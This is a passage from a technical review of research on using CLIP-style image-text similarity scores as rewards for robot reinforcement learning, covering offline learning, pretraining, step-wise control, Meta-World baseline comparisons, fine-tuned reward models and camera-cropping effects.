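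The largest encoder that Mostajabdaveh and Zhou tested, a version of Google's SigLIP 2, was little better at telling left from right. It scored 52.7 percent in the photograph search, only 1.2 points more than the ResNet-50 model. Stacking may be a little easier, because some encoders did better on photographs of things on and under other things, with scores from 50.5 to 72.8 percent. There may also be a limit in principle, since *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) proves that a space of CLIP's kind can't accurately represent both spatial locations and spatial relationships. But the proof concerns a general-purpose space, and a reward for two blocks on one table requires much less.

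Later researchers mostly kept the division of labour and replaced the handwritten part. In *A Real-to-Sim-to-Real Approach to Robotic Manipulation with VLM-Generated Iterative Keypoint Rewards* (2025), the system marks points on the objects, and a vision-language model writes the reward function in code, using the points' positions. That function gives partial credit for approaching the object and for moving it towards its target, which Mahmoudieh and colleagues' yes-or-no reward couldn't do. *VLS* (2026) likewise reduces the scene to a few points in space and has a model write rewards based on the distances between them.

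## Lighter uses: stored data, pretraining and step-by-step steering

The plain CLIP reward failed on every manipulation task when Mahmoudieh and colleagues trained agents on it alone. Other researchers used the score in less demanding ways: to label recorded attempts, to pretrain an agent before it gets the real reward, and to choose a robot's next small movement. Each use produced some useful behaviour, but no agent learned a manipulation task by trial and error from unmodified CLIP's score alone. The main trial of each use also didn't test whether a meaningless score would have done as well as CLIP's.

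### Learning from recorded attempts

In *offline reinforcement learning*, an agent learns from recorded attempts and can't try anything new. Cui and colleagues tested this on recordings from their simulated kitchen, with the difference score as the reward and internet images as goals. They trained a decision transformer on the scored recordings.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, introduced this type of policy. It predicts the next action in a sequence, much as a language model predicts the next word. For each step of a recording, the sequence contains the observation, the action and the *return-to-go*, which is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end:

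$$\hat R_t=\sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'}$$

As with Kim and colleagues' CoinRun policy, the user asks for a high return after training, and the network picks actions like those that led to high returns in the recordings.

Suppose two recordings start with a robot arm in front of a closed microwave. In one, the arm pulls the door open and the scores add up to 40. In the other, the arm misses the handle and the scores add up to 25. Behaviour cloning learns from both equally, while a decision transformer conditioned on a return of 40 should copy the first.

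In the kitchen, the decision transformer reached 90.8 percent of the expert's return, compared with 80.7 percent for behaviour cloning and an average of 81.2 percent for the recordings. The score therefore seems to have closed about half the gap between cloning and the expert.

That result holds "when goal images with high similarity are selected", but Cui and colleagues don't explain how they selected them. Elsewhere they suggest keeping the goal images that most resemble the robot's own view. A program could do this without knowing which attempts succeeded. If they instead picked the images that gave the best results, the figure is too optimistic. They also don't report results for each task or the spread between runs.

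As in CoinRun, the agent can't search for frames that CLIP overrates, so a bad score can at worst make it copy the wrong recordings. Chen, Lu and colleagues similarly conjecture that algorithms which maximise a learned estimate of future reward exploit its errors. Their method uses a decision transformer, which doesn't maximise such an estimate.

The CLIP score may only have had to separate good attempts from bad ones. On a set of simulated movement tasks, Chen, Lu and colleagues' decision transformer averaged 56.1 on a scale where an expert gets 100, while cloning just the best tenth of the data averaged 56.7 and cloning all of it averaged 39.5. Cui and colleagues didn't try cloning only the recordings with the highest CLIP scores, which might have worked just as well.

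### Would other labels have worked?

Offline methods can succeed even with rewards that are plainly wrong. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents, many with rewards that were all zero, random, or the true reward with its sign reversed. Many of these agents still did well. The researchers attribute this to offline algorithms avoiding actions that lead outside the recorded data, and to people tending to record sensible behaviour.

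Their results for decision transformers are directly relevant to the kitchen experiment. On 15 tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm, decision transformers did almost equally well with every reward, whether or not the reward was correct. The recordings resembled those of Cui and colleagues, with 10 attempts per task from a scripted policy and 100 from the same policy with noise added.

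If the kitchen decision transformer's performance depended just as little on its rewards, something else must explain why it outperformed cloning, possibly its memory of earlier steps. In the Atari game Breakout, Chen, Lu and colleagues' agent scored 267.5 when it could see the last 30 steps and 73.9 when it could see only one. Cui and colleagues call reward the major difference between their two methods, but they don't say whether the cloned policy also saw earlier steps. Training the decision transformer on shuffled CLIP scores would have shown whether the rewards explained its lead.

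Venkataraman, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback*, included a comparison of this kind. They labelled recordings with the plain CLIP reward for a sentence, and also tried giving every step the same reward. Their learning algorithm estimates future rewards and favours the recorded actions that lead to higher ones. These are the success rates for opening a drawer in Meta-World, in percent:

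| Source of recordings | True reward | Plain CLIP reward | Same reward everywhere | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 99 | 0 | 19 | 4 |
| Partly trained agent | 95 | 24 | 84 | 88 |
| Expert agent | 99 | 99 | 100 | 100 |

The reward labels hardly matter when the recordings come from an expert. With recordings from the partly trained agent, CLIP's score clearly hurt performance, since a constant reward got 84 percent despite containing no information about the task. Stored data keeps an agent from finding new ways to exploit CLIP's errors, but a misleading score can still steer it towards the worst behavior in the data.

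This is consistent with the kitchen result, because Cui and colleagues used goal images and the difference score, which had ranked frames far better than sentences did. But it makes a control experiment with wrong rewards more important.

Venkataraman and colleagues' own method produces better labels by having a larger vision-language model compare pairs of frames, then training a reward network on those comparisons. On the recordings of random actions, it reached 91 percent, while the CLIP reward got zero.

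Other researchers have moved in the same direction. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) calls similarity rewards "often noisy and inconsistent" and describes asking large models for preferences or ratings as a promising alternative. In *Reward Generation via Large Vision-Language Model in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a large model first analyses the changes between recorded frames, then rates each action from 0 to 10. In *VLP*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2025) kept CLIP's encoders but trained another network on top of them to compare videos. On four Meta-World tasks, including closing a door and pressing a button, VLP's preferences agreed with scripted ones 93 to 100 percent of the time.

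### Learning a reward from rankings

Cui and colleagues also used the difference score to rank whole recordings, then learned a new reward from the ranking. They used T-REX, a method that Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. T-REX trains a network $\hat r$ to give higher total rewards to higher-ranked recordings. For two recordings $\tau_i$ and $\tau_j$, the probability that the second is better is

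$$P(\tau_i\prec\tau_j)=\frac{e^{\sum_{s\in\tau_j}\hat r(s)}}{e^{\sum_{s\in\tau_i}\hat r(s)}+e^{\sum_{s\in\tau_j}\hat r(s)}}$$

An agent then learns by ordinary trial and error, with $\hat r$ as its reward. The first stage uses only the ranking of the recordings, so the narrow range of CLIP's scores is not a problem.

The method also works when some rankings are wrong. Brown and colleagues scrambled the order of recordings of a simulated hopping robot, and the method still performed well with up to about 15 percent of the pairs wrong. In another test, people ranked videos of Atari play with 63 to 88 percent accuracy, depending on the game, and the resulting agents still outperformed the demonstrator in five of eight games.

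For the kitchen tasks, Cui and colleagues tested whether the learned rewards ranked pairs of clips in the same order as the true reward. CLIP's best accuracy ranged from 71.7 to 86.3 percent across tasks. The average was 77.9 percent for CLIP, 77.8 for ResNet50 and 76.5 for MoCo, although CLIP had ranked single frames much better than either when the goals were internet images. Ranking whole attempts may be easier because errors in single frames partly cancel when the scores are added up.

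Agents trained on the learned rewards beat behaviour cloning in two of five tasks. The comparison isn't quite fair to T-REX, which learns from frames alone, while cloning also needs the recorded actions. T-REX agents explore, so they can reach situations that are absent from the recordings and where the learned reward is too high. This may partly explain why the result is less impressive than the decision transformer's.

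### Pretraining before the real reward

In *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning*, Adeniji, Xie and colleagues (2023) looked for a use of such scores that could tolerate their unreliability. They plotted the CLIP difference score and scores from two models trained on video, R3M and InternVideo, over an expert's attempts at simulated robot-arm tasks. All three were "highly noisy" and failed to rise smoothly even though the robot was doing the task correctly. They concluded that an agent trained directly on these scores was unlikely to learn a stable solution.

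Their method, LAMP, works in two stages. During pretraining, the simulator fills a table with random objects and changes the textures of the room. The agent receives an instruction, such as picking up one of the objects, and this reward:

$$r=0.9\,r_{\text{novelty}}+0.1\,r_{\text{language}}$$

The novelty term is a kind of curiosity reward, and the language term measures how well the agent's frames match the instruction. In the second stage, the agent trains on a single task with a hand-coded reward.

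Training on the true reward can correct mistakes learned in pretraining. If a noisy score teaches the arm to reach for a cup and then hover above it, the true reward still favours lifting the cup, and the agent can already reach it. Unlearning the hovering takes extra training time, but the true reward gives the agent no incentive to continue it.

The main version used R3M for the language term. R3M was trained on first-person videos with written descriptions to give scores that rise over the course of each video. Agents pretrained this way consistently learned faster than agents starting from scratch, and did about as well as or better than agents pretrained on novelty alone. Each result is an average of three runs.

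Adeniji and colleagues tried CLIP on one task, picking up a cup. With $F$ for the image encoder, $L$ for the text encoder, $s_0$ for the first frame and $x_0$ for an instruction that reverses the requested action $x$, the language reward was

$$r_i=\big(F(s_i)-F(s_0)\big)\cdot\big(L(x)-L(x_0)\big)$$

This is the difference score, but not divided by the vectors' lengths. The cosine version can give a half-open door the same score as a fully open one, and this version avoids that flaw. R3M gave consistently good results on the cup task, and the researchers write that CLIP "can also perform reasonably well".

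It is unclear how much of that was due to CLIP. If the weights stayed the same, novelty made up nine-tenths of the pretraining reward. In a separate test with R3M, Adeniji and colleagues replaced the instructions with lines from *Hamlet*. Agents pretrained on Shakespeare did much worse than those pretrained on sensible instructions when the reward included the novelty term, but about as well when it didn't. So the meaning of the instructions mattered only in combination with novelty, perhaps because sensible instructions kept the agent's exploration focused on the objects. They didn't repeat this test with CLIP.

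LAMP also needs a hand-coded reward for every final task. It can shorten training, but the original appeal of using CLIP was to avoid programming rewards.

### Choosing the next movement

Shibata, Deguchi and Taguchi (2024), in *CLIP Feature-Based Randomized Control Using Images and Text for Multiple Tasks*, did without a learned policy altogether. The user supplies an instruction and its opposite, such as "open a drawer with a drawer handle" and "close a drawer with a drawer handle". The robot then repeats three steps:

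1. Make a small random movement.
2. Compare the change between the last two camera frames with both sentences.
3. Move further in the same direction if the change matches the instruction better, and back if it matches the opposite better.

With $\Delta h$ for the change between the image vectors, and $g_1$ and $g_2$ for the vectors of the instruction and its opposite, the choice depends on

$$R_1-R_2=\frac{\Delta h}{\|\Delta h\|}\cdot\left(\frac{g_1}{\|g_1\|}-\frac{g_2}{\|g_2\|}\right)$$

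This is closely related to the difference score but covers a single movement instead of the whole attempt. Its sign determines the direction, while its size matters little because the controller rescales each value by the size of recent ones.

A robot that uses CLIP to choose between two directions at each step can reach its goal even if many of the choices are wrong. If CLIP is right 73 percent of the time, 100 choices give on average 46 more steps forward than back, with a standard deviation of about 9. At 50 percent, the robot wanders. This assumes the errors are independent. If CLIP always picks the wrong direction when a drawer is half open, the robot will get stuck there.

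Shibata and colleagues tested six simulated tasks in Meta-World, with 100 trials each, and two tasks on real robots, with 30 trials each. In the real-robot tasks, a two-wheeled robot had to put a chair under a table, and an arm had to place a red box next to a yellow one. The table gives success rates in percent, with *text accuracy* in brackets. Text accuracy is the share of image pairs for which CLIP correctly judged whether the object had moved towards its target.

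| Task | Small CLIP | Large CLIP | Small CLIP, fine-tuned | Target position known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close drawer | 59 (50) | 66 (73) | 93 (94) | 93 |
| Open drawer | 22 (49) | 49 (69) | 94 (95) | 98 |
| Close door | 96 (55) | 98 (73) | 99 (97) | 99 |
| Open door | 17 (63) | 21 (78) | 82 (94) | 89 |
| Close window | 93 (52) | 93 (71) | 93 (90) | 96 |
| Open window | 87 (68) | 89 (73) | 90 (91) | 93 |
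| Real chair | 43 (66) | 23 (50) | 83 (89) | 100 |
| Real box | 27 (48) | 50 (73) | 80 (95) | 100 |

The researchers conclude that higher text accuracy leads to higher success. This holds fairly well when comparing models on the same task, but some of the successes can't be due to CLIP. The small model closed the window in 93 percent of trials, although its text accuracy was 52 percent, barely above chance. In the simulator, the controller also used the handle's true position to steer the gripper towards it, which alone may be enough to push a door or window shut. Trials with random choices in place of CLIP's would have shown how often this happens.

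Opening the drawer and the door are therefore more informative tasks. Large CLIP scored 49 percent on the drawer and 21 percent on the door, while a conventional reinforcement learning agent scored zero on both. But that agent had to learn all six tasks with one policy in 3,000 episodes, and it did better than large CLIP on three of the other four. Its zeros are weak evidence that the tasks are hard, since an agent that Venkataraman and colleagues trained on the true reward learned to open the same kind of drawer.

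The text accuracy figures may also be higher than CLIP's accuracy during control. Shibata and colleagues measured them on randomly chosen pairs of images, which can be far apart in the task, but during control CLIP compares frames that are one small movement apart.

On the real robots, the two results with a text accuracy near 50 percent roughly show what happens without useful guidance. The robots succeeded in 23 and 27 percent of those trials, or 15 of 60 in total. They succeeded in 28 of 60 when unmodified CLIP judged the changes better than chance, a difference that is unlikely to be luck. So its score helped real robots, though the small model was better for the chair and the large one for the box, and a user wouldn't know in advance which to choose.

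The real-world tasks were also simpler than they sound. The researchers rigidly attached each robot to the object it was moving, so the robot never had to grasp anything or decide where to push. A motion-capture system tracked the object's position, and the camera stayed still.

Fine-tuning brought the success rates to at least 80 percent on all eight tasks, but it used information that a typed goal was meant to replace. Shibata and colleagues collected 100,000 images from the six simulated tasks and recorded the object's distance from its target in each. They used those distances to decide whether a pair of images should match the instruction or its opposite. For the real tasks, they collected 4,000 samples from each robot by steering it by hand.

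*Large Reward Models* (2026) uses a similar choice as a reward for trial-and-error learning. A fine-tuned vision-language model writes a short comparison of physical changes, then outputs +1, −1 or 0. The comparison is meant to tie the reward to what happens to the objects rather than to superficial changes in the image.

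## Reaching and Meta-World tasks: later tests with CLIP as the baseline

From 2023, many tests of CLIP rewards on robot arms came from researchers who used CLIP as a baseline for another method they were developing. In these comparisons, agents that learned by trial and error from CLIP's unmodified score alone solved none of the arm tasks. Adding CLIP's score to a success signal made almost no difference. By 2026, researchers who wanted rewards from camera images often trained a reward model on robot data.

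### Nearing a target

Reaching is the simplest task for a robot arm. The gripper has to move to a target position without holding anything, and a hand-coded reward can be the negative distance to the target. Most manipulation tasks also begin with a reach, so a useful score should at least rise as the gripper approaches the object.

In *FuRL*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) checked this on an expert's attempt at pressing a button in Meta-World. They plotted each frame's similarity to the instruction "press a button from the top" and the gripper's distance from its goal. The similarity reflected some of the progress but often didn't match it.

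The encoder in this plot was LIV, which starts from CLIP's weights and is trained further on videos of people working in kitchens, so the plot is only indirect evidence about unmodified CLIP.

The researchers also plotted scores for 50 attempts each by an expert, a partly trained policy that never succeeded, and a policy that moved at random. The expert's scores overlapped heavily with those of the partly trained policy. Some frames from failed attempts scored at least as high as the expert's frames of the completed task.

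In a window-closing task, agents trained with such scores learned to move the arm close to the window but never touched the handle. In a door-opening task, they moved the arm to where the gripper would be after opening the door, again without touching the handle. A plausible explanation is that the arm's final pose makes the image look more like a finished task than the door's angle does.

### Reaching with unmodified CLIP

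Fu and colleagues also tested unmodified CLIP on ten Meta-World tasks, including reaching. The reward combined a success signal with a small amount of the CLIP score:

$$r_t=r_t^{\text{task}}+0.05\,\cos\big(\text{image embedding of } o_t,\ \text{text embedding of } g\big)$$

The task reward was −1 at each step without success and 0 at each step with it. The policy received exact positions from the simulator, but not the position of the target, and the encoder saw the camera image. Each run lasted a million steps. These are the success rates in percent over five runs:

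| Task | Instruction | Success signal only | Signal plus CLIP | Signal plus LIV | Similarity only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | "Reach a goal position" | 60 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Close drawer | "Push and close a drawer" | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Open drawer | "Open a drawer" | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open door | "Open a door with a revolving joint" | 50 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Close window | "Push and close a window" | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
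| Open window | "Push and open a window" | 80 | 80 | 40 | 0 |
| Press button | "Press a button from the top" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of all ten | | 37 | 38 | 28 | 0 |

The other three tasks, which involved pushing a puck, placing a puck and inserting a peg, had zeros in all four columns.

Four of five reaching runs succeeded with CLIP and three of five without it, so CLIP's lead comes from a single run. The instruction names no object or place, so it is hard to see how CLIP could have directed the gripper to the target. The averages of 37 and 38 percent are effectively equal. One of the figures behind them, 50 percent, must be slightly wrong, because five runs that each either succeeded or failed can't average that.

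The reward formula helps explain why CLIP made so little difference. Before the first success, the task reward is −1 at every step, so only CLIP's score makes one state better than another. After that, the agent gains 1 for each further step of success, while a similarity difference of 0.03 is worth only 0.0015. So the score can mainly affect how soon the agent first succeeds. When the researchers varied the score's weight in their own method on two tasks, large values usually worked badly because the score distracted agents from the task reward.

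The last column shows agents that received no success signal. The researchers credit this baseline to Rocamonde and colleagues, but don't say whether it used CLIP or LIV. Goal-baseline regularization also scored zero on every task. The drawer-closing result is the most informative, because agents with only the success signal learned that task in all five runs. Ordinary exploration evidently closes the drawer quickly, but without the success signal, no agent learned to close it from the similarity score.

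The researchers' own method, FuRL, keeps the encoders frozen and trains two small networks on top of them to score frames from successful attempts above frames from failures, and later frames of a success above earlier ones. Until the first successes, a second agent that learns only from the success signal takes turns with the first in controlling the arm. This helps when the score has left the first agent stuck.

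With CLIP as its encoder, FuRL averaged 70 percent and succeeded at reaching in all five runs. Much of this success came from better exploration. In the version with LIV, taking turns raised the average from 28 to 54 percent, and training the small networks raised it to 76.

### Scoring only the last frame

In *RoboCLIP* (2023), Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues judged CLIP more harshly. Their method uses S3D, a video model trained on short clips of people doing everyday activities. Despite its name, the method isn't built on CLIP, as Alakuijala, McLean and colleagues point out in *Video-Language Critic* (2024). S3D compares 32 frames from an attempt with a sentence or a demonstration video, and the agent receives the similarity as a single reward at the end.

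This worked with sentences such as "robot closing green drawer" on three Meta-World tasks: closing a drawer, closing a door and pressing a button. The agents could complete the tasks before receiving any task reward. They also earned more than twice as much task reward as agents trained with two standard imitation methods, each of which learned from one demonstration.

Sontakke and colleagues then replaced S3D with CLIP, which scored only the last frame of each attempt against a sentence. They found no useful signal for pretraining, and the agents did very badly before they received the task reward. The researchers suggest that a still image contains no information about motion or task completion.

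The part about completion is doubtful, since a person can see from one photograph whether a drawer is closed. The comparison also changed the type of goal as well as the number of frames. The best version in the same tests used a demonstration video as its goal, while CLIP used a sentence.

Rewarding only the last frame also makes small differences in CLIP's scores harder to learn from. Suppose a finished task scores 0.27 and an unfinished one 0.24. An agent that holds the finished state for 100 steps receives 3 more under the plain CLIP reward, but only 0.03 more if only the last frame counts. Multiplying the final reward by 100 would restore the difference, but it would also amplify any noise in that frame's score, which averaging over many frames would reduce.

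LAMP reported a more favourable pretraining result, with CLIP performing "reasonably well" on picking up a cup, but it used a different score and a different test. It rewarded the agent with a difference score at every step, alongside a novelty reward, and then measured how quickly the agent learned from a hand-coded reward. Sontakke and colleagues measured whether the agent could already do the task. An agent that had only learned to reach for the cup would fail their test but could still have a head start in LAMP's.

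### Comparing pictures and recognising movements

Wang and colleagues' CLIP baseline solved CartPole but failed on three Meta-World tasks: opening a drawer, pushing a ball into a goal and sweeping a cube into a hole. It also failed on three other tasks, which involved cloth, rope and a glass of water.

The paper's own method, which learns a reward from a large model's comparisons of frames, did substantially better than asking the large model to rate each frame from 0 to 1. The improvement therefore comes partly from the form of the question, not only from using a more capable model.

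Dang and Edelkamp (2023), in *CLIP-Motion*, changed what the model had to recognise. They divided each task into a sequence of movements and a finished state. For picking and placing, the sequence is reaching the puck, grasping it, moving it to the goal and having it near the goal. A fine-tuned CLIP model looks at the frames before and after an action and chooses the best-matching description. If that description is number *I* in a sequence of *n*, the reward is

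$$r=\frac{I}{n}$$

Reaching the puck therefore earns 0.25 and grasping it earns 0.5. Actions that fit none of the descriptions earn nothing. The larger reward for grasping gives the agent a reason to continue after reaching, the point at which several of the agents in *FuRL* stopped.

Dang and Edelkamp compared the movement reward with Meta-World's hand-coded rewards and with a CLIP model that, following Mahmoudieh and colleagues, was fine-tuned to match single frames to a description of the goal. The six tasks were pressing a button, opening a drawer, closing a window, sliding a plate sideways, picking and placing, and pushing an object back. Over three runs of 500,000 steps each, the movement reward outperformed both alternatives overall. A version that used the simulator's exact positions to identify movements did better still, because the image version sometimes misclassified movements.

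Beating a hand-coded reward is less impressive than it sounds because those rewards rely largely on distances, which Dang and Edelkamp argue can miss necessary steps such as hooking the gripper behind a drawer handle. They wrote the sequence of steps for each task themselves and collected 100,000 labelled samples per task to fine-tune CLIP. The trial didn't include unmodified CLIP, so it can't show how much the fine-tuning helped. But it suggests that recognising the goal in a single frame is a weaker guide than recognising the movements that lead there, even when both models have been fine-tuned.

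### Adding CLIP to a working reward

In *Reward-Zero* (March 2026), Zhang and colleagues gave CLIP an easier job by adding its score to a hand-coded reward that already worked. Their score combines similarity to the goal sentence with a penalty for resembling the first frame:

$$\Phi=0.7\,\cos(\text{frame},\text{goal})-0.3\,\cos(\text{frame},\text{first frame})$$

The researchers report 72 percent accuracy in ordering stages of completion, which is the 13 of 18 steps discussed earlier. The penalty inflates this figure. Their slower alternative, based on written descriptions of each frame, got at most 12 of 18 right.

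The penalty for similarity to the first frame can affect the score more than similarity to the goal does. In a hypothetical example, a robot finishes its task, and similarity to the goal rises from 0.22 to 0.27 while similarity to the first frame falls from 1 to 0.85. The score rises by 0.08, of which 0.035 comes from the goal and 0.045 from the change in the image.

The full reward also includes a bonus that is supposed to switch on near completion. Its size depends on

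$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\Phi-0.7)}}$$

With the values in the example, $\Phi$ is about −0.07 at the finished state, and the bonus is less than a thousandth of its full size. A threshold of 0.7 would make more sense if the score compared two sentences, as it does in the researchers' first definition. Unless they changed the threshold or rescaled the score for CLIP, the bonus had almost no effect.

The main training test was another reaching task, this time for a simulated four-legged robot instead of a gripper. The robot had to walk to a target, and the goal sentence was "The quadruped robot is at the target position". Over two million steps, agents with the extra CLIP reward learned faster and succeeded more often than agents with the hand-coded reward alone.

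This is one of the better results for adding CLIP to another reward, but its cause is uncertain. Penalising resemblance to the first frame encourages a robot to leave its starting point, which helps whenever it has to walk somewhere. The researchers didn't test the penalty by itself or try a meaningless goal sentence. By default, they computed the score only once every 25 steps, so the agent made little use of CLIP's speed.

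The task was also visually easy, because the robot's whole body moves across the scene. This task and opening a cabinet drawer produced the most reliable rises in the ranking test. Inserting a peg gave a much weaker signal. The peg is about 7 pixels wide in CLIP's input image and fits inside one of the 32-pixel squares that this version of CLIP divides the image into.

### Rewards trained on robot data

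Roy, Barbeau and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models*, measured what fine-tuning adds to a CLIP-like encoder. They fine-tuned SigLIP 2, a newer model from Google, on 132 expert attempts at Meta-World tasks, then tested on three tasks left out of the training data.

In the first test, the model picked which of two frames had the higher hand-coded reward. The frames came from random and imperfect behaviour, as they would early in an agent's training. Unmodified SigLIP 2 was right 46.9 percent of the time, slightly below the 50 percent expected from guessing, and the best fine-tuned version was right 68.9 percent of the time.

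The second test measured whether a model's score rose over the course of expert attempts, on a scale from −100 (falling throughout) to 100 (rising throughout). The unmodified model averaged −18 on this scale, and the best fine-tuned one averaged 63. Of the three tasks, pressing a button is the closest to a pure reach, since success depends mainly on bringing the gripper to the right place. On that task, the unmodified model's results from three camera positions were −73, −20 and −12, so its score tended to fall as the expert made progress. An agent that maximised this score could learn to keep away from the button.

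When the researchers combined the three views, even the best fine-tuned version averaged only 7 on opening a door, which requires a reach followed by a pull.

In *ReWiND*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap on 17 Meta-World tasks that were not in their reward model's training data. They measured the correlation between each model's score and time in successful demonstrations. The correlation was −0.03 for LIV as released and 0.55 for LIV fine-tuned on 100 demonstrations of other tasks. It was 0.83 for ReWiND, which was trained on the same demonstrations and a large collection of other robot recordings.

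The researchers also had each model rank failed, nearly successful and successful attempts. The rank correlation with the true order was 0.82 for ReWiND and −0.32 for LIV as released, which means LIV tended to rank worse attempts higher. The video model from *RoboCLIP* scored 0.01 on the first test and 0.00 on the second, although it had been used to train agents successfully on three tasks. Either those tasks suited it unusually well, or an agent can sometimes learn from a score that does badly on tests like these.

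*ReWiND* reports no result for OpenAI's CLIP, and some later work doesn't test unmodified similarity scores. *Rewarding DINO* (Krack, Jülg and colleagues, 2026), for example, compares its trained reward model only with hand-coded rewards and a success signal. The recent evidence against unmodified scores therefore comes mostly from two related models, LIV and SigLIP 2.

### How far to trust a baseline

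Researchers have little reason to carefully tune a method they hope to beat. A CLIP reward depends on the wording of the goal, the size of the model and the weight of the score relative to other rewards, and a poor choice of any of these can make CLIP look worse than it is. For example, Fu and colleagues phrased their goals as commands, although other groups found that CLIP works better with descriptions of a finished state. Fu and colleagues also found that more detailed instructions sped up learning on two tasks with their own method, but they don't report trying those instructions with the CLIP baseline.

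The failures in the trial by Wang and colleagues are the most credible. Their CLIP baseline solved CartPole, so a basic programming error is unlikely to explain why it solved nothing else. They also altered the robot scenes in ways that should have helped it. The earlier failures at pushing, stacking and placing are consistent with these results. In those tests, the researchers had worded each goal as a description of a picture.

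The near tie between 37 and 38 percent in *FuRL* is also fairly reliable for those prompts and that weight, since neither method compared was the researchers' own. The zero success rates for similarity alone are less secure, because it is uncertain which encoder was used and no success on an easier task confirms that the baseline was working. The conclusion in *RoboCLIP* is weaker still, because it rests on one unfavourable way of giving the reward.

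Researchers have less room to neglect a CLIP baseline when they test it on stored frames, because these tests don't depend on the settings of a learning algorithm. Roy and colleagues' result covers three tasks and three camera positions, though a different goal sentence might have helped. Zhang and colleagues had the opposite incentive in *Reward-Zero*, because they wanted CLIP to succeed. They chose the formula accordingly, yet their score still failed to rise at some stages.

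Alakuijala and colleagues took more care with their baselines than most. They fine-tuned five earlier reward models on the same Meta-World videos as their own model, and chose their own model's settings on a different benchmark. Still, adding R3M, one of the five, to a success signal lowered the average success rate on six unseen tasks from 41 to 16 percent. A poor result for an added score therefore doesn't necessarily mean it was set up carelessly.

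Model size is still the best reason to think a stronger CLIP baseline is possible, since it determined whether Rocamonde and colleagues' humanoid learned to kneel. Zhang and colleagues used ViT-B/32, one of the smaller versions of CLIP, and Fu and colleagues don't give the size of theirs. A fair test would run the largest CLIP model on reaching and drawer-closing, with goals written as captions, and compare it with an agent rewarded only for success.

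## Camera position, cropping and occlusion

A CLIP reward depends on the camera as well as the goal, because CLIP scores a picture of the scene. Standard preprocessing crops out a quarter of a 4:3 frame's width and shrinks small objects to a few pixels. When researchers changed only the camera, scores for the same pose shifted by several hundredths, which is often as large as the gap between a finished task and an unfinished one. Averaging scores over several cameras lowers the reward for poses that look right from only one side, but one bad camera can make the average misleading.

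### What CLIP receives from a camera frame

Most CLIP models take square images of 224 by 224 pixels. Rocamonde and colleagues took their larger models from OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP. By default, OpenCLIP's *preprocess cfg* shrinks a frame until its shorter side fits. In the copy of its code on Hugging Face, the next step keeps the central square and discards the rest.

Preprocessing for CLIP shrinks a 640 by 480 pixel camera frame to 299 by 224, then keeps only the central 224 by 224 square. This crop discards a quarter of the width, equivalent to a strip 80 pixels wide on each side of the original frame. If a drawer lies in one of those strips, it will be missing from CLIP's input, even though the user can see it on the monitor.

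A block 30 pixels wide in the camera frame is 14 pixels wide after the frame is shrunk to CLIP's input size. ViT-B/32, the small CLIP model that Zhang and colleagues used, divides its input into 49 patches of 32 by 32 pixels and first turns each patch into a vector. The block covers 0.4 percent of the whole picture and at most 19 percent of any one patch. If the real block is 5 centimetres wide, the last 2 centimetres of a push move it fewer than 6 pixels. CLIP could in principle detect this movement, because a patch's vector depends on all its pixels, but the effect on the overall score is likely to be small.

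Other ways of preparing the frame have their own costs:

| Preparation | Width of the block in pixels | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Shrink the short side to 224, keep the central square | 14 | A quarter of the width |
| Shrink the long side to 224, add bars above and below | 10.5 | A smaller block |
| Squash the whole frame to 224 × 224 | 10.5 (14 high) | Distorted shapes |
| Shrink the short side to 336, keep the central square | 21 | A quarter of the width, more computation |
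| Cut out 240 × 240 pixels, then shrink to 224 | 28 | 81 percent of the picture |

The 336-pixel option requires a CLIP model built for that image size. The 336-pixel model in OpenCLIP's documentation, a version of ViT-L-14, uses patches 14 pixels wide, so the block would span one and a half patches.

Cropping to a smaller square works with any model. A 240-pixel square doubles the block's width in the picture compared with the default and quadruples its share of the area, to 1.6 percent. But it covers only 40 centimetres of table. If the user centres it on the target and the block starts 25 centimetres to one side, the block is outside the picture and the score can't guide the arm towards it. The square could follow the block, but then a program would have to locate the block in every frame, which a CLIP reward is meant to avoid. Squares smaller than 224 pixels magnify the picture without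 adding detail.

A tight crop can also remove the context that makes an object recognisable. Without its cabinet, a drawer front looks like a pale rectangle. *RMTL* (2026), which uses a vision-language model to score manipulation scenes, describes the same trade-off between cameras. A close-up may leave out the overall pose, and a wide view may lose the fine detail of contact.

### The arm in front of the object

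Cui and colleagues plotted their difference score over real recordings of a robot opening a refrigerator, a microwave, a cabinet, an oven and a drawer. The score was sensitive to how they cropped the frames and to the arm covering the object. They give example curves but don't measure the size of either effect. The problem applies to all three of their encoders, so it isn't specific to CLIP.

They add that sensitivity to occlusion "often requires removing the robot arm from the camera view". They don't specify which images had the arm out of view. This matters for their ranking results because an open door is easier to recognise with no arm in front of it.

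A real robot can't remove its arm from the camera's view while using it. Cui and colleagues suggest using software to find the arm's pixels and replace them with plausible background. But that background may not match what is behind the arm. If the arm covers the gap between a door and its frame, the software may draw the door closed or open, and the reward will depend on which. Removing the arm may not be enough either, since Wang and colleagues made the arm transparent and still solved no robot-arm tasks with the CLIP score.

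*MARVL* gives a geometric argument that irrelevant changes in the image can lower the score even when the robot is making progress. Cosine similarity divides by the length of the whole image vector, including the parts unrelated to the goal. Suppose an image vector has a component of 3 towards the goal and 4 in an unrelated direction. Its cosine with the goal is 3/5, or 0.60. If the robot's progress raises the first component to 3.3, but its arm swings into view and raises the second to 5, the cosine falls to 0.55.

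*MARVL* also plots the raw CLIP reward over successful attempts at simulated tasks. The reward swings widely and often falls even as the robot approaches the goal. The plot doesn't separate the effect of the arm from other causes.

### Which camera shows which relation

A single picture can also lack the information that the goal depends on. When Mahmoudieh and colleagues wrote the rules for captioning their training images, they chose the camera according to the relation:

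- **Left, right, above, below and between:** a front camera.
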